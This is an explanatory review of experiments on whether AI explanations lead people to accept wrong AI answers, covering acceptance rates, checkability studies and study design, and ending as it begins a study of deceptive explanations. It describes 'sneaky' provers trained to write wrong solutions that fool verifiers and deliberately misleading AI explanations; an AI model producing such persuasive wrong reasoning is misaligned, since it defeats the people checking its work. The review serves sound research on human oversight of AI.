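# When explanations make people accept wrong AI answers: the experiments and how to design studies of checkability

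## The basic experiment: AI advice with and without an explanation

Research on AI-assisted decisions studies whether people use an AI system's answers, and whether they use them when they should. In the basic experiment, researchers show people a series of questions with the AI's answers, some of which are wrong. Some people see only the answers, and others also see an explanation for each one.

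The *judge* is the person who decides whether to accept the AI's answer. An *explanation* is anything shown beside the answer as a reason for it, such as highlighted words, a written rationale, a trace of step-by-step reasoning, or a set of similar cases. It doesn't have to describe how the AI actually arrived at the answer. Researchers randomly assign judges to conditions, called *arms*. The *answer-only arm* is the one without an explanation.

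In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults questions drawn from books of odd facts. One question was whether all people are born with fingerprints. The AI, called Theta, answered yes, explaining that fingerprints form between the 10th and 16th weeks of gestation through an interaction of genes and environment, and that even identical twins have different prints. The answer is wrong because a rare genetic condition leaves some people with smooth fingertips from birth. The explanation covers only how fingerprints form in people who have them, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. Participants, who were asked not to search the web, could accept Theta's answer by answering yes or reject it by answering no.

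Theta was fictional. The researchers had ChatGPT write one argument for the right answer to each question and another for the wrong answer, and they deleted the argument to make the answer-only version.

### The four outcomes

A trial like this can end in four ways, since the AI is right or wrong and the judge accepts or rejects its answer. The table gives invented counts for two arms, each with 100 trials where the AI is right and 100 where it is wrong.

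| Outcome | Answer-only arm | Explanation arm |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, judge accepts | 60 | 85 |
| AI right, judge rejects | 40 | 15 |
| AI wrong, judge accepts | 40 | 65 |
| AI wrong, judge rejects | 60 | 35 |

The *right acceptance rate* is the share of correct AI answers that judges accept. It is 60% in the answer-only arm and 85% in the explanation arm. The *wrong acceptance rate* is the share of wrong AI answers that judges accept, which is 40% in the answer-only arm and 65% in the explanation arm. Overall accuracy is the share of trials in which the judge accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. That is 60 + 60 = 120 of 200 trials without the explanation and 85 + 35 = 120 of 200 with it, or 60% in both arms. Judges who saw the explanation accepted 25 more wrong answers, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

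In general, if p is the share of AI answers that are correct, R the right acceptance rate and W the wrong acceptance rate, then

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W).

Here R and W both rose by 25 points and p is one half, so the gain and the loss cancel. They would not cancel if p were different. The explanation's *break-even accuracy* is the AI accuracy at which they cancel.

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong AI answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The paper's definition also includes handing a decision to an AI that should not make it, but in the basic experiment only the third row of the table counts as overreliance. An explanation increases overreliance when it raises the wrong acceptance rate.

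*Discrimination* is how well judges tell correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they accept answers in general. The simplest measure is the right acceptance rate minus the wrong acceptance rate, which is 20 points in both arms of the invented example. By that measure, the explanation made judges more likely to accept answers but no better at telling which were correct.

Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty, makes the same distinction. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice, counting it as a hit when people follow correct advice and a false alarm when they follow wrong advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can miss a change in how much evidence people demand before they accept an answer.

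In the experiment with Theta, on trials without web links, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. Judges accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had kept only questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong, so the wrong answer was often the intuitive one.

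*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Judges followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice, so the data give no evidence that explanations made judges better at telling the two apart.

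The effect was starker in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), where judges decided whether factual claims were true. One arm read a ChatGPT verdict with its explanation, and another read Wikipedia passages with no verdict. Overall accuracy was 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, though, accuracy was only 35% with the explanation, compared with 54% with the passages and 49% for people who saw only the claim. Each arm had only 16 judges, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the 19-point gap between explanation and passages, which doesn't show in the overall averages, is large enough to take seriously.

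### Why a reason was expected to help

The case for explanations rested on the sensible idea that a person who sees an incorrect explanation should look harder at the answer that comes with it, and so notice that the answer is wrong (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*).

Sometimes the explanation does help a judge catch the error. Theta also wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million, so Brazil's share is about half. One judge wrote back: "213 isn't two thirds of 430. Wouldn't that be less than two thirds?" Judges who saw only the answer didn't have these figures to check it against.

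If explanations generally worked like this, people in the explanation arm of the invented example might accept 85 right answers and only 25 wrong ones, and their accuracy would be 80%. The larger hope was for *complementary performance*, where human and AI together are more accurate than either alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) set this standard for such teams.

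For an explanation to help a judge catch a wrong answer, the flaw has to show in the explanation and the judge has to notice it. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in the explanations for only 3 of their 12 wrong answers. The fingerprint explanation, which has no such contradiction, is more typical. Judges accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

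Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation critically is about as much work as solving the problem, many will do neither and simply accept the answer. In their maze experiments, explanations did reduce overreliance when the task was hard enough and the explanation made checking comparatively easy.

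### Checkability studies

*Checkability* is how well an output lets a judge find out whether an answer is correct when the judge could not easily have produced that answer. A checkability study measures this with human judges who are weaker at the task than the AI. The AI's output is in a format meant to help them, such as a proof in small steps or a list of arguments for and against. The study has the same structure as the experiments above, with the format replacing the explanation, and its results can be described with the same four outcomes.

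Much of the interest comes from the prospect that people will have to approve AI work they could not do themselves. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and Chen (2024), working at OpenAI, wanted solutions to school mathematics problems that were "clear and easy to check", a property they call legibility. They trained small "verifier" models to predict whether a solution was correct, "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people judging the solutions in limited time became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. Sneaky solutions are wrong by design, so falling accuracy on them means that people accepted wrong solutions more often. An average over both kinds of solution would have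 obscured this, much as it does in the invented table.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give checkability a formal definition with two conditions. They call an AI's solutions checkable if some verifier exists that meets both:

- *Completeness*: whenever the AI's solution is correct, the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: whenever a solution is incorrect, the verifier rejects it, whoever wrote it and however cleverly.

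In the terms of the table, completeness is a right acceptance rate of 100% and soundness is a wrong acceptance rate of 0%. Human judges will reach neither. No experiment can fully test soundness, because it covers every wrong solution that anyone could write, and an experiment measures the wrong acceptance rate only on the wrong solutions it includes. A judge who catches an AI's unintentional mistakes may still accept an argument built to deceive. Kim and Lee used a small language model as the verifier and ran no tests on people.

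Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come close to a pure checkability study. They took problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates, who could follow an argument about such problems but mostly not solve them. Each judge saw eight problems with the AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and said whether each answer was correct. A correct judgement earned 25 cents. There were five arms of 25 judges. Three of them matter here:

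| What judges saw with the AI's answer | Right acceptance rate | Wrong acceptance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answer-only arm) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The AI's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Two formats produced equal accuracy, but the rates at which people accepted wrong AI answers differed by seven points. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

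Their figures support a weaker claim. Judges accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by about 21 points in both explanation arms, against 6 in the answer-only arm, so by this measure the traces helped judges discriminate as much as the two-sided arguments did. The traces also didn't raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers. Judges who read the two-sided arguments were more reluctant to accept any answer, right or wrong, but the seven-point difference is only about seven judgements out of a hundred or so, and chance could easily produce it.

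### Answering the question and ruling on the answer

The main difference between the two kinds of study is that the judge in an advice study usually answers the question themselves, with the AI's answer in view, while the judge in a checkability study decides whether the AI's answer is correct.

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's wrong answer means giving the right one. That isn't true when there are more options. On the four-option law school admission questions that Bansal and colleagues used, a judge who recognizes that the AI's answer is wrong still has three options left and may pick another wrong one. That trial counts as a failure in an advice study but as a success in a checkability study, because the judge caught the error.

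The judge's prior knowledge can distort the results in the opposite direction, by producing a large gap without any checking. A judge might ignore the AI and answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. This judge would agree with 70% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. That 40-point gap is far larger than any in the table above.

Much of the agreement in advice studies can come about this way. In ten datasets that Berger and colleagues assembled, people's first answers already matched the AI's in about two thirds of cases. Where they differed, people mostly kept their own answer. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong.

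A checkability study needs judges who would struggle with the question alone. Palod and colleagues asked their judges before each problem whether they could solve it. In the answer-only arm, where judges saw no explanation, those who said they knew the answer at once correctly judged whether the AI was right 80.0% of the time. Those who said they could not solve the problem did so 46.7% of the time, slightly below chance. When judges who said they could not solve the problem were given a reasoning trace to read, they were correct 58.9% of the time.

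## Choosing a task and an AI accuracy at which overreliance can show

If the AI is much better than the judges at a task, judges who accept its answers without checking will still do well. A study that reports only accuracy can then make overreliance look like a benefit. Several early studies of explanations had this problem.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. Workers who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance. A simple text classifier was right 87% of the time. Workers who also saw the classifier's answer were right 61.9% of the time. Adding an explanation raised this to 69.7% when the explanation was two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, and to 72.5% when it was a heatmap shading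 the ten most influential words.

So the heatmap seems to have made judges almost 11 points more accurate. But they could have gained about as much by accepting more answers indiscriminately. Suppose an explanation raises the right and wrong acceptance rates by the same amount, d. By the formula in the previous section, accuracy then changes by

p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d.

When the AI is right 87% of the time (p = 0.87), raising acceptance by ten percentage points adds 7.4 points to the judges' accuracy without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge who accepted every answer would score 87%, well above the accuracy of any arm in the experiment.

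Most of the heatmap's benefit probably came from judges accepting more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Judges who saw it accepted 78.7% of the answers. Had they accepted right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have been 0.87 × 78.7% + 0.13 × 21.3% = 71.2%, only slightly below the 72.5% they scored. On a two-option task, overall acceptance and accuracy determine both acceptance rates, which here were about 79% for right answers and 74% for wrong ones. A heatmap that shaded random words also raised acceptance, to 73.4%, so part of the effect didn't depend on which words were shaded.

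Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) made the same criticism in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. When the AI is so much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them more willing to accept its answers will improve their decisions by default.

The hotel study was not unusual. Bansal and colleagues tabulated eight earlier results, and in all eight the AI alone did better than people working with it. Five of those results are below.

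| Task | Measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen in surgery | AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Predicting apartment prices | Average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

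The 74.6% for hotel reviews comes from an arm in which Lai and Tan told judges that the AI was about 87% accurate and gave them no explanation. Among the arms with explanations, the heatmap arm did best, at 72.5%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, estimated how much anyone could have gained on the hotel reviews by choosing when to follow the AI. They imagined an ideal decision-maker who sees a person's answer and the AI's and always picks the one more likely to be right. This decision-maker did only marginally better than someone who always followed the AI, so the researchers concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

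The imbalance still appears in current work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against defendants who don't respond to a lawsuit. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. Reviewers with the AI followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got right, but they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. That is a fair argument for using the system, but overall accuracy would have hidden the overreliance if the researchers hadn't counted those cases separately.

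### Matching the AI's accuracy to the judges'

If judges are guessing, they gain nothing from indiscriminate acceptance when the AI is right exactly half the time, because (2p − 1) × d is then zero. But judges who know something about the task already agree with most of the AI's right answers, so their rate of accepting right answers has less room to rise than their rate of accepting wrong ones.

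A model that Berger and colleagues use for yes-or-no questions takes this into account. Judges form their own answer, keep it if the AI agrees, and switch to the AI's answer in some share of disagreements. Let h be the accuracy of judges working alone. Now suppose an explanation makes them switch in an extra share d of disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong. They gain where only the AI was right and lose where only they were right. The difference between those two shares of trials is always p − h, so accuracy changes by

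d × (p − h).

If the AI and the judges are equally accurate, switching to the AI's answers indiscriminately doesn't change the judges' accuracy on average. Any rise in accuracy then has to come from judges getting better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This is the main argument for matching the AI's accuracy to the judges', and it holds even if people and the AI tend to fail on the same questions.

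Matching the judges' accuracy to the AI's doesn't make overreliance visible in average accuracy, though. Suppose both are right 84% of the time, with independent errors, and judges switch to the AI's answer in an additional 10% of the cases where they disagree with it. They then accept right answers 1.6 points more often and wrong answers 8.4 points more often. Average accuracy doesn't change, because right answers are common enough for the gains to cancel the losses. A matched study therefore still has to report what happened when the AI was wrong.

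Zhang and colleagues partly matched the accuracy of people and the AI. Their participants predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. To help them, the researchers gave them 20 practice trials and showed how often people with each characteristic earned that much. They also sampled cases evenly across the AI's confidence levels. This included more cases that were hard for the AI and lowered its accuracy from 84% to 75%, closer to the 65% that people achieved alone. The explanation, a chart of how much each characteristic had contributed to the AI's prediction, made no significant difference to acceptance or accuracy. But only nine people saw it, far too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

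### The experiment by Bansal and colleagues

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger matched experiment. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require logical reasoning but no legal knowledge. After screening, each arm had about 100 people.

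Pilot groups working without AI help got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. The researchers then chose 50 reviews of each kind on which their AI, a fine-tuned language model, was right 84% of the time. They left out reviews with no clearly correct answer. On the 20 LSAT questions, the AI was right 65% of the time.

One arm worked without the AI. In the baseline AI arm, judges saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The other arms added an explanation, in one of three forms:

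- *Top answer*: a case for the AI's answer only. For reviews, this meant highlighting the words that counted most towards it.
- *Top two*: a case for the AI's answer and a case for its second choice, in different colours.
- *Adaptive*: a case for the top answer when the AI was confident, and for the top two when it wasn't.

The researchers devised the adaptive form themselves. In their pilot study, a case for the top answer made people slightly more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the second case reduced this effect. They hoped to use each form where it helped most.

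For reviews, software picked the words to highlight. Pilot participants had complained about the quality of such highlights, so an extra adaptive arm used phrases that one of the researchers had chosen by hand. For the LSAT questions, a researcher condensed the explanation of the correct answer from a preparation book and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong options. When the AI chose a wrong option, judges therefore read a competent argument for it, which makes the LSAT task a fairly severe test.

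Payment also discouraged blind agreement, at least on the reviews. Judges earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. Someone who always followed the AI would score 84% and miss both bonuses. On the LSAT, however, the bonus thresholds were 30%, 50% and 85%. Always following the AI would score 65%, so only the top bonus required judges to do better than the AI.

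People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews they reached 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Earlier studies had not found this complementary performance. Adding an explanation for the AI's top answer did not significantly change accuracy on beer reviews (88%, p = 0.24), book reviews (p = 0.22) or the LSAT (p = 0.64). The adaptive explanations did no better, and hand-picked phrases did not significantly improve on automatic ones.

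### What happened when the AI was wrong

Although these averages were flat, Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's top answer tended to make judges more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made judges less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT. These results are the basis for the paper's best-known conclusion, that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

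On the book reviews, by contrast, judges who saw the case for the AI's top answer were about 5 points *more* accurate on the AI's wrong answers than judges who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that most of these mistakes were easy for people to spot. Judges learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have become wary after a few obvious AI errors. In a sample of written comments, 30% of judges in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. But the researchers also write that human and AI errors overlapped most on the book reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the AI's mistakes there being easy to spot.

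The significance tests in Bansal and colleagues' paper compare overall accuracy. The paper shows the split between right and wrong AI answers in a graph with confidence intervals, but reports no test of whether an explanation's effect differed between the two, or of the drop on wrong answers by itself. The flat overall result is therefore better established than the split that is supposed to explain it. The pilot study gives the split some support, since it also appeared there with beer reviews and a different AI model, but one of the three main tasks contradicts it.

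Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data by comparing the judges with an ideal decision-maker who accepted the AI's answer just as often but always on the best occasions. They concluded instead that the judges' performance suffered a little from accepting the AI's answers too often and much more from accepting them on the wrong occasions. On this analysis, an explanation that only made people more sceptical would have helped very little, because they needed to be shown which answers to doubt.

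### How many wrong answers, and which ones

The AI was wrong on eight of the 50 reviews (84% accuracy) and seven of the 20 LSAT questions. Everyone in a task saw the same items, so each task's results about wrong answers come from seven or eight items, although hundreds of people judged them.

The 5-point gain on book reviews is fragile because it is an average over only eight reviews. A 40-point gain on one review could produce it, even if the explanation had no effect on the other seven. In each set of reviews, seven of the eight wrong answers fell in the low-confidence half, where the adaptive display, like the top-two display, showed the case for both answers. When the AI was wrong, the adaptive and top-two arms with automatic highlights therefore differed on only one review per set.

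Adding participants gives a better estimate of how people respond to those eight reviews, but not of how they would respond to eight others. Suppose an explanation's true effect varies from one wrong answer to the next with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented but plausible figure). With eight wrong answers, the choice of items alone contributes a standard error of 20 ÷ √8, or about 7 points, however many people take part. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 45 wrong answers.

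In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 people to predict New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Only some of them could see the formula behind the model's predictions. On ten ordinary apartments, seeing a simple formula did not make people follow the predictions more closely. Two other apartments were unusual, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. For one of these, an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw the formula corrected the model's prediction less than people who didn't.

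A second experiment, with 750 new people and lower prices, gave the same result. Because it reused the same apartment, the result is good evidence about how people respond to that apartment but much weaker evidence about how they respond to model errors in general. For the other unusual apartment, a real one with two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction in either experiment, though people who saw it predicted the price less accurately.

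The researchers showed everyone the same apartments because a random selection adds noise and makes differences between arms harder to detect. That makes sense if the question is about those particular apartments, but a study meant to support conclusions about AI errors in general needs a larger pool of items. Each judge needs to see only part of that pool. Lai and Tan used 320 hotel reviews, of which the classifier got about 42 wrong. Each judge saw 20 reviews, and five judges in each arm read each review. Their experiment had other problems, but it sampled AI errors far more widely than the matched experiment did.

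The kind of error matters as well as the number. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A researcher could nearly double the measured catch rate by planting larger errors. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in emergency medicine, placed the AI's wrong recommendations in borderline cases to make them look realistic. Such errors are probably harder to catch than random ones.

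Selecting items by the AI's confidence also changes which errors judges see. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. People who saw the AI's two leading answers did much better than people who worked alone when the AI was right, and no better when it was wrong. The finding about wrong answers draws on 76 items, far more than eight reviews. But the analysis can't show how people handle the AI's high-confidence errors, which may be more dangerous.

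Researchers who write the AI's answers themselves can choose at random which questions it gets wrong. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simulated AI was wrong on 6 of 21 questions, which the researchers picked at random, two for each concept covered. This keeps right and wrong answers from falling on systematically different questions. An AI's natural errors usually come on harder questions, where an explanation may have a different effect because of the difficulty and not because of the error. However, natural errors have the advantage of being the ones people will actually encounter.

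### What share of the answers should be wrong

Researchers have mainly set the share of wrong AI answers by matching the AI's accuracy to people's, making half of its answers wrong, or copying its accuracy in real use.

Matching the AI's accuracy to people's suits a study of whether the two can do better together, because neither blindly agreeing with the AI nor ignoring it has an obvious advantage. But where people are skilled, a matched AI gives few wrong answers to study. Matching also depends on a pilot group that resembles the main one. People in the beer pilot scored 87%, but those who worked alone in the main experiment scored only 82%, so an AI meant to be slightly less accurate than people turned out to be slightly more accurate.

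A design in which the AI is right on half the items gives the most precise comparison of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, for a given number of items. With 20 items, it includes ten wrong answers, while an AI that is 85% accurate gives only three. If responses to right and wrong answers are equally variable, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 40% larger with the 17–3 split than with the even split.

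In a checkability study, an AI that is right half the time is often also as accurate as the judges. Judges who can't solve the problems will, without help, be right about the AI's answers roughly half the time, so accepting every answer would not make them more accurate. The study of entrance-exam problems by Palod and colleagues uses this design.

Few people would use an AI that is wrong half the time, and judges may notice the errors and become suspicious. Researchers who want to avoid this often set the accuracy somewhat higher. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used sets of ten hard questions on which the AI was right six times, so that it would be useful but fallible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) set the AI's accuracy at 66% in most arms, to make its advice useful without encouraging people to follow it uncritically. The emergency medicine study used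 75% for similar reasons, but that left each participant with only three wrong recommendations.

Researchers can more easily be honest with judges about the AI's accuracy when the study has a realistic share of wrong answers. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) told participants that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was true of both the full dataset and the images they saw. If half the answers in a study are wrong, telling judges the AI's real-world accuracy would mislead them, and telling them that half are wrong would put them on guard.

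A realistic AI accuracy can also leave few wrong answers to study. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people judging tutors' responses to students, kept the AI at 80% to reflect real data, which left four errors in each set of 20 tasks. The researchers also made the AI right on the first five tasks in every set, so that early mistakes would not put people off. Seeing this run of good advice before any errors probably made participants accept more wrong answers, and a study that lets errors fall anywhere may not reproduce the same rate.

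The share of wrong answers may change how well people catch them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people looking for targets in images missed more of them when targets were rare. In one experiment, where 10% of the images contained a target, they missed more than half of the targets. If people miss rare AI errors in the same way, judges in a study where half the AI's answers are wrong will catch a larger share of the errors than they would with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. Those experiments didn't involve AI advice, so the size of the effect on people judging AI answers is unknown.

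This limits what a half-and-half study can establish about real use. Researchers can recalculate the judges' accuracy for an AI that is right more often, but only by assuming that judges would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates. They can test this assumption directly by giving another group of judges the same kinds of items with a realistic share of wrong answers. That group needs to be large because each judge will see few errors, but it would show whether people who rarely see a wrong answer still notice one.

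## Choosing what the explanation is compared with

The measured effect of an explanation is a difference between two arms, so it depends on what judges see in the comparison arm. Researchers have mainly used four kinds of comparison arm.

| Judges in the comparison arm see | What the difference from the explanation arm measures |
|---|---|
| The question, without any AI | The combined effect of the answer and its explanation |
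| The AI's answer (the answer-only arm) | What the explanation adds to the answer |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | Whether a reason does more than a number |
| The answer and an explanation without content | What the content does, apart from the mere presence of a reason |

### No AI

An experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), shows how comparing explanations with no AI can mislead. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completes a pattern. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, then with the AI's answer in view, then with an explanation as well. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation added.

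A researcher who compared only the first and last figures would report that explained advice raised accuracy by 11.8 points. But the answer accounts for all of that gain:

48.8 − 37.0 = (49.8 − 37.0) + (48.8 − 49.8) = 12.8 − 1.0.

The explanation did make people more confident. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer and rose only when they read the explanation.

Significance tests can mislead in the same way. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether job applicants met the criteria for a post. The researchers wrote the résumés so that exactly half of the applicants qualified. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. In three of the experiments, one group got no advice, one got advice alone, and one got advice with an explanation, which was either a heatmap over the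 résumé or a bar chart showing how well the applicant met each criterion.

| Experiment | No advice | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per résumé | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bar chart | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

In the first experiment, only the heatmap arm was significantly more accurate than the arm without advice. But it was just 0.7 points more accurate than the answer-only arm, a difference that could easily be chance. If the study had included only the heatmap and no-advice arms, it would have looked like evidence that heatmaps help recruiters.

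The formula in the previous section predicts the small gains from advice itself. People working alone were right about 72% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time, so switching to its answers indiscriminately could hardly change their accuracy.

A no-AI arm is still worth including, because researchers need it to test for complementary performance and to see how often judges would have reached the AI's answer on their own.

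### A field experiment with and without a narrative

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) used both a no-AI arm and an answer-only arm in a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that runs competitions for social ventures. The evaluators were 72 people with ties to the programme, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 156 community volunteers. They made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 real submissions to a competition on global health equity were good enough to go on to the next round.

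Evaluators made some decisions without AI. For others, they saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the submission, either alone or with a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. Each evaluator was randomly assigned to two of these three conditions. This lets the researchers compare the same person's decisions under both, but someone who has just read a series of narratives may treat a bare recommendation differently.

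Evaluators who saw no recommendation made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time, compared with about 75% in both AI arms, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the 2026 version of the study. So most of the agreement in the AI arms would have occurred without any advice. Okoone also gives an overall acceptance rate of 67%, which is close to the average of the three arms, so it probably includes evaluators who never saw the recommendation.

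Although overall agreement was about the same with and without the narrative, the first version of the study found an effect on one kind of decision. When the AI recommended failing a submission on subjective criteria, meaning ones open to interpretation, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a narrative. The narrative made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. The pattern was the same for experts and volunteers.

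The versions differ on whether AI recommendations with narratives improved decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference version, both AI arms outperformed people working alone, and adding the narrative brought no improvement over the bare recommendation. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that in the 2026 version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with narratives did not. Both versions have the same number of evaluators and the same competition, so the difference probably comes from the analysis, not new data.

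Both versions support concluding that the narrative did not make decisions better than the recommendation alone. The 2026 version suggests that it made them worse, but a significant improvement in one arm and not in the other doesn't establish this. The two arms could differ very little, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it, so they need to be compared directly.

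The 2026 version also examines which mistakes people made. With narratives, evaluators more often followed the AI in rejecting submissions that deserved to advance. They also advanced fewer submissions that deserved rejection, according to Okoone. Both changes would appear if evaluators became more willing to reject, even if they were no worse at telling good submissions from bad. But Wright also reports that narratives reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which an evaluator correctly goes against the AI's advice, and this reduction is closer to direct evidence of overreliance.

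### When experts decide which answers are wrong

All these findings about quality depend on a panel of four experts. A submission counted as deserving to advance if the panel thought it did, and the AI counted as wrong when it disagreed with the panel. Lane and colleagues acknowledge in the first version that creative work has no single correct evaluation, and that its quality can be hard to measure even after someone has put the idea into practice.

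A panel's mistakes matter most for the AI's wrong answers. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 items and the panel misjudges 10% of the answers at random. The panel marks 18 of the 20 wrong answers as wrong, but it also marks 8 of the 80 right answers as wrong. Almost a third of the 26 answers it marks as wrong are therefore right.

If judges accept 80% of the truly right answers and 40% of the truly wrong ones, the measured wrong acceptance rate is

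(18 × 40% + 8 × 80%) ÷ 26 = 52%.

The panel's mistakes make the judges look much more gullible than they are, and make the explanation's effect look smaller than it is. If an explanation raised acceptance of truly wrong answers by 10 points and left acceptance of right answers unchanged, the measured rise would be only 7 points.

Real panels make systematic mistakes. If experts undervalue unconventional ideas, an evaluator who rejects the AI's advice and advances one will count as mistaken. Lane and colleagues also worry, in the conference version, that narratives may lead people to reject unconventional submissions with high potential. A study that relies on a panel should at least report how often the panelists agreed and repeat the analysis on the items where they were unanimous. Those items will usually be easier, so the result may not hold for the rest.

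Cecil and colleagues avoided the problem by writing résumés to fit known criteria. This makes the task more artificial but leaves no doubt about which advice was wrong.

### Misleading explanations

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI that labeled the headline true or false, and they could revise their rating. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the label, and the other also saw a reason for it.

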